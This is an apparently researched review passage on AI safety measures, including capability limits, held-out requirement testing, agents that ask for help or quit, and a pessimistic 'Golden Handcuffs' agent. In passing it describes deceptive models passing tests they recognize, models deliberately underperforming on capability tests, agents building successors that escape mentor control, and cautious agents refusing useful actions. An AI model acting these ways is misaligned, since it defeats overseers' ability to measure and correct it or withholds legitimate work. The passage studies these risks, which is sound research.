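No theory can yet predict how a large model will behave on new kinds of input, so developers also look for safety measures that depend less on these predictions. Each measure requires its own assumption, which may or may not be easier to check.

### Models too weak to do serious harm

If a model can't cause a catastrophe, its safety doesn't depend on how its goals generalize. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low, makes this kind of argument first, claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It later claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of experience with earlier Anthropic models. This later claim assumes that findings about one model generalize to the next, an assumption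 the claim about capabilities doesn't need.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the AI evaluation organization METR, reviewed this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

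Limited ability is a good reason to trust a particular model at a particular time, but that reason gets weaker as models improve. To show that a model's abilities are limited, evaluators need tasks that it can't do, and they are running out of them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

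In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That month, METR (2026) also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable results, but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), said that Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that its best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, so they could no longer measure progress.

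Ajeya Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead (Cotra 2026, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Anthropic lists a limitation of its own argument, which is that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale. Capability tests also rely on the assumption that the model is trying, because a model that deliberately did badly would seem safer than it was.

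### Testing on requirements the model has not seen

Once a model can do serious harm, developers need evidence about what it will do. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose measuring one kind of generalization instead of assuming it. They divide what developers want into many separate requirements, each with its own kind of input, its own loss and a maximum acceptable average loss.

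A self-driving car might be required both to drive like a human on ordinary roads and to avoid collisions in rare hazards. If training used a single average loss, a model could make up for hitting more obstacles by predicting slightly better how people steer on wide, empty roads. Setting a separate limit for each requirement prevents this.

Developers train the model on some requirements and then test it on others, drawn at random from the same source. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1. To show that a model exceeds the limit by more than γ on at most a share ε of requirements, with a chance of at most δ of wrongly passing a model that doesn't meet this standard, developers need:

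- 2 ln(1/δ)/ε new requirements
- ln 2/(2γ²) new examples of each

For γ = 0.1, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this takes 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in total. The model has to stay within the limit on all 600 requirements. If it badly violates a requirement, 35 examples will reveal this at least half of the time. So if it badly violates more than 1% of requirements, each test has at least a 0.5% chance of catching a violation, and the chance that the model passes all 600 is at most 0.995^600, or about 5%.

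This result holds however developers train the model, as long as they finish training before they draw the test requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate the gap between a model's performance on its training requirements and on all requirements. Halving the estimate's error takes about four times as many tests, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove no method can avoid in general.

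Another of their theorems concerns a method in which developers train a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models met least well, and then pick one at random whenever they need an answer. On average, this mixture satisfies every training requirement if some single model could satisfy practically every requirement with room to spare, and if each round of training finds a nearly optimal model for the current weighting of the requirements.

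Nobody can check the first condition in advance. The second is easier to check, because the proof only requires each new model to do well enough on the weighted average, which developers can measure with new examples. But the method could take a lot of computation. With 600 requirements and a margin of 0.1, developers would have to train a model in each of about 30,000 rounds to get the theorem's guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the average of those models, so some of them could violate a requirement badly.

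Developers could train a model in some other way and still use the 600 tests. But they would have to assume, without being able to check, that the source of requirements includes everything that matters. If it would never produce a requirement about models copying themselves, for example, passing the tests is no evidence about whether the model would do so. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could generate the requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model it was testing. Like broadening the training set, their method works best when someone knows what to vary.

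The tests also have to be safe to run. A deceptive model that recognized them could pass all 600. A disaster that happens on one in 10,000 inputs would rarely show up in 35 examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a model needs before it will do well on new ones.

### Asking for help

Plaut assumes that agents will meet situations nobody anticipated, and wants to train them to recognize these situations and act cautiously. The coffee-making robot, for example, would ask what to do about the vase.

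Plaut uses an example to show why an agent can't always learn by trial and error. The agent has to choose between two actions, one that leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and one that leads to a reward of 0, with no way back. If nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Most guarantees in learning theory avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake.

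Plaut and colleagues proved guarantees for two algorithms that don't assume this. One can ask a mentor to demonstrate the right action. The other has no mentor but can abstain by following a fallback policy known to be safe.

| | With a mentor | Without a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| In unfamiliar situations | Asks for a demonstration | Abstains, for a reward of 0 |
| Standard of comparison | The mentor | The best possible policy |
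| How knowledge carries over | What is right in one situation is a guide to similar ones | The reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar |
| Other main assumptions | An exact measure of similarity, and a limit on the complexity of what the agent has to learn | An exact measure of unfamiliarity, and situations drawn independently from a fixed distribution |

Both guarantees limit regret, which here is the total reward an agent loses compared with the standard in the table. Regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average loss per step approaches zero. For the first algorithm, the number of requests for help also grows more slowly than T. If it grew like √T, the agent would ask 1,000 times in its first million steps and 10,000 times in its first 100 million, so the rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%.

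Low regret limits the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe reduces reward by one unit at every later step, and that in the first half of a run of T steps, the agent has probability p of causing one that the mentor would have avoided. This adds at least pT/2 to the agent's regret. If the agent does no better than the mentor in other ways and its regret is √T, then p is at most 2/√T. This limit is 2% for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.2% for a run of a million. The guarantee is weak for short runs, and it doesn't protect against the mentor's own mistakes.

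The second algorithm explores outwards from familiar situations. Suppose its normal policy earns a reward of 1 in a familiar situation, and the reward falls by at most 2 for each unit of distance from it. The reward is then at least 0 at a distance of 0.5, but could be as low as −5 at a distance of 3. The agent tries its normal policy in the nearer situations, where the possible loss is small enough to accept, and abstains in the more distant ones, even though the policy might have worked there. In longer runs, it can explore further.

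These assumptions are reasonable for many tasks but not all. Two cars that narrowly miss each other are in almost the same situation as two that collide, but the results are completely different. Plaut lists learning from such close calls as an open problem. The assumption of a fixed distribution fails when the world changes or an attacker chooses the inputs. Abstaining also has to be safe, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop.

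### Recognizing the unfamiliar

Both algorithms assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut and colleagues tested more realistic methods on CoinRun, using an agent that had learned to go right instead of getting the coin. They compared ways of deciding when the agent should hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level.

The more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing levels at random. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with the same small probability at every step.

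The second method works because an agent that misses the coin spends longer in the level. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, it has about a 40% chance of asking within 50 steps and a 99% chance within 500. But this helps only because running to the wall does no harm; if the wrong goal were dangerous, the request would often come too late. Even the best methods had only moderate success.

Plaut suspects that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than researchers usually test such detectors on. The coin, the wall and the monsters looked the same as in training. Only their arrangement had changed, and that mattered only because of the goal the agent was supposed to pursue.

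Similarly, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray look almost identical, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a useful measure of similarity should place them far apart. It is still unclear whether existing detectors use anything like the right measure.

The probabilities that language models assign to their answers give some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. Earlier work had found that base models are well calibrated, so that answers they give a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found that models trained for chat were poorly calibrated, and that more capable ones were no better. But in both base and chat models, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models.

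A model's probabilities can be enough to decide when to ask for help if they are higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. If a model always gave its right answers a probability of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.8, it would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would catch every error. But developers would need questions with known answers to find the threshold, and would have to assume it also worked for new kinds of question.

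### Letting agents quit

Language-model agents often have no mentor to ask, so Plaut and colleagues tested whether the agents would quit risky tasks. They gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools, and an AI judge scored each model's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models that they could quit at any time raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. A longer prompt told them to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. This lowered helpfulness by 0.03 and raised safety by 0.40 on average, or by 0.64 among the proprietary models.

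This is a large gain for a few sentences of instructions that anyone can add to a prompt. But the researchers didn't test a prompt that mentioned safety without the option to quit, so mentioning safety might account for much of the gain. They also used only one set of tasks, and an average score doesn't show whether an agent would quit in the rare case where continuing would be catastrophic.

A misaligned agent might not quit or ask for help even if it recognized the danger. Plaut accepts this and proposes training agents to be uncertain about their own objective, so that asking for help is a good way to pursue it. The approach isn't meant to catch misaligned agents after training. It assumes that the training works as intended, so it doesn't remove the risk of deceptive alignment.

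### Caution without a separate detector

Another line of work uses an agent's uncertainty about the world to make it cautious. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter designed an idealized agent that very probably never causes an unprecedented event of a given complexity, yet eventually performs at least as well as its mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a simpler version in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026).

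The agent predicts its environment by Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Its actual rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it treats rewards as low as −L as possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected average future reward, weighted toward the near future, is −1 or less.

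Suppose the agent gives a probability p to receiving −L at every step from now on. The best it can hope for otherwise is a reward of 1 at every step, so:

expected reward ≤ (1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − (L + 1)p

This is −1 or less when p is at least 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a mentor takes over whenever the agent's estimated chance of permanent disaster is at least 0.2%.

New events raise p because of the same ambiguity that Ebtekar and colleagues illustrated with "safe" and "saferous". For any event that hasn't happened yet, one theory is that rewards will continue as before. Another is that they will continue until the event happens and then be −L forever. Both theories fit the past equally well, so no amount of good experience can favor the first over the second. The second theory's weight depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the event.

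Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent will never cause a given event before a mentor does, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a constant. So the agent will never cause a bad event that is simple enough to describe and that the mentors never cause, even if nobody tells it which events are bad.

The agent needs no separate detector, but like Solomonoff induction, it can't be run on any computer. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it. They also note that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint. If so, a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

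### What caution costs

People have to answer the agents' requests for help. If 1,000 agents each take 100 actions an hour and ask for help with 1% of them, their supervisors receive 1,000 requests an hour. The agents also need something safe to do while they wait. Plaut argues that agents doing high-stakes work should always have at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to make some companies use them without any.

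The proofs show that requests eventually become rare, but this may take a very long time. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also hands over control at random times to learn from its mentors, on a schedule they chose for the proof. Suppose the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so that rewards beyond the next few hundred steps count for little. A mentor would then be in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

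Safety handovers are in addition to these. The proof limits their expected number to L × ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), where w is the weight the agent first gives to the true environment and γ is the discount factor. If it takes 20 bits to describe an event and C is 10, L has to be about a billion. With w = 2^−100 and γ = 0.99, the limit is then about 7 trillion. The real number could be much smaller, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

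Cautious agents also refuse useful actions. The Golden Handcuffs agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so its restraint can prevent a new kind of cure as well as a new kind of disaster, if the result is simple to describe and beyond its mentors' abilities. A smaller L would permit more of both. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether any setting is both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

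A predictor, which only answers questions, has an advantage over an agent because it can usually decline to answer without causing harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. The Scientist AI guardrail relies on the predictor's ability to decline safely.

Any practical version of these measures still needs the model to recognize unfamiliar or risky situations, including kinds it never met in training. This assumption is weaker than the usual one, because the robot only has to notice that the vase might matter, without knowing whether breaking it would be bad. But it is still an assumption about generalization, and it failed in CoinRun. Developers could test it by training a model to be cautious in some kinds of unfamiliar situation and checking whether it is also cautious in others. These tests,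 too, would cover only situations that someone had thought of and could safely create.
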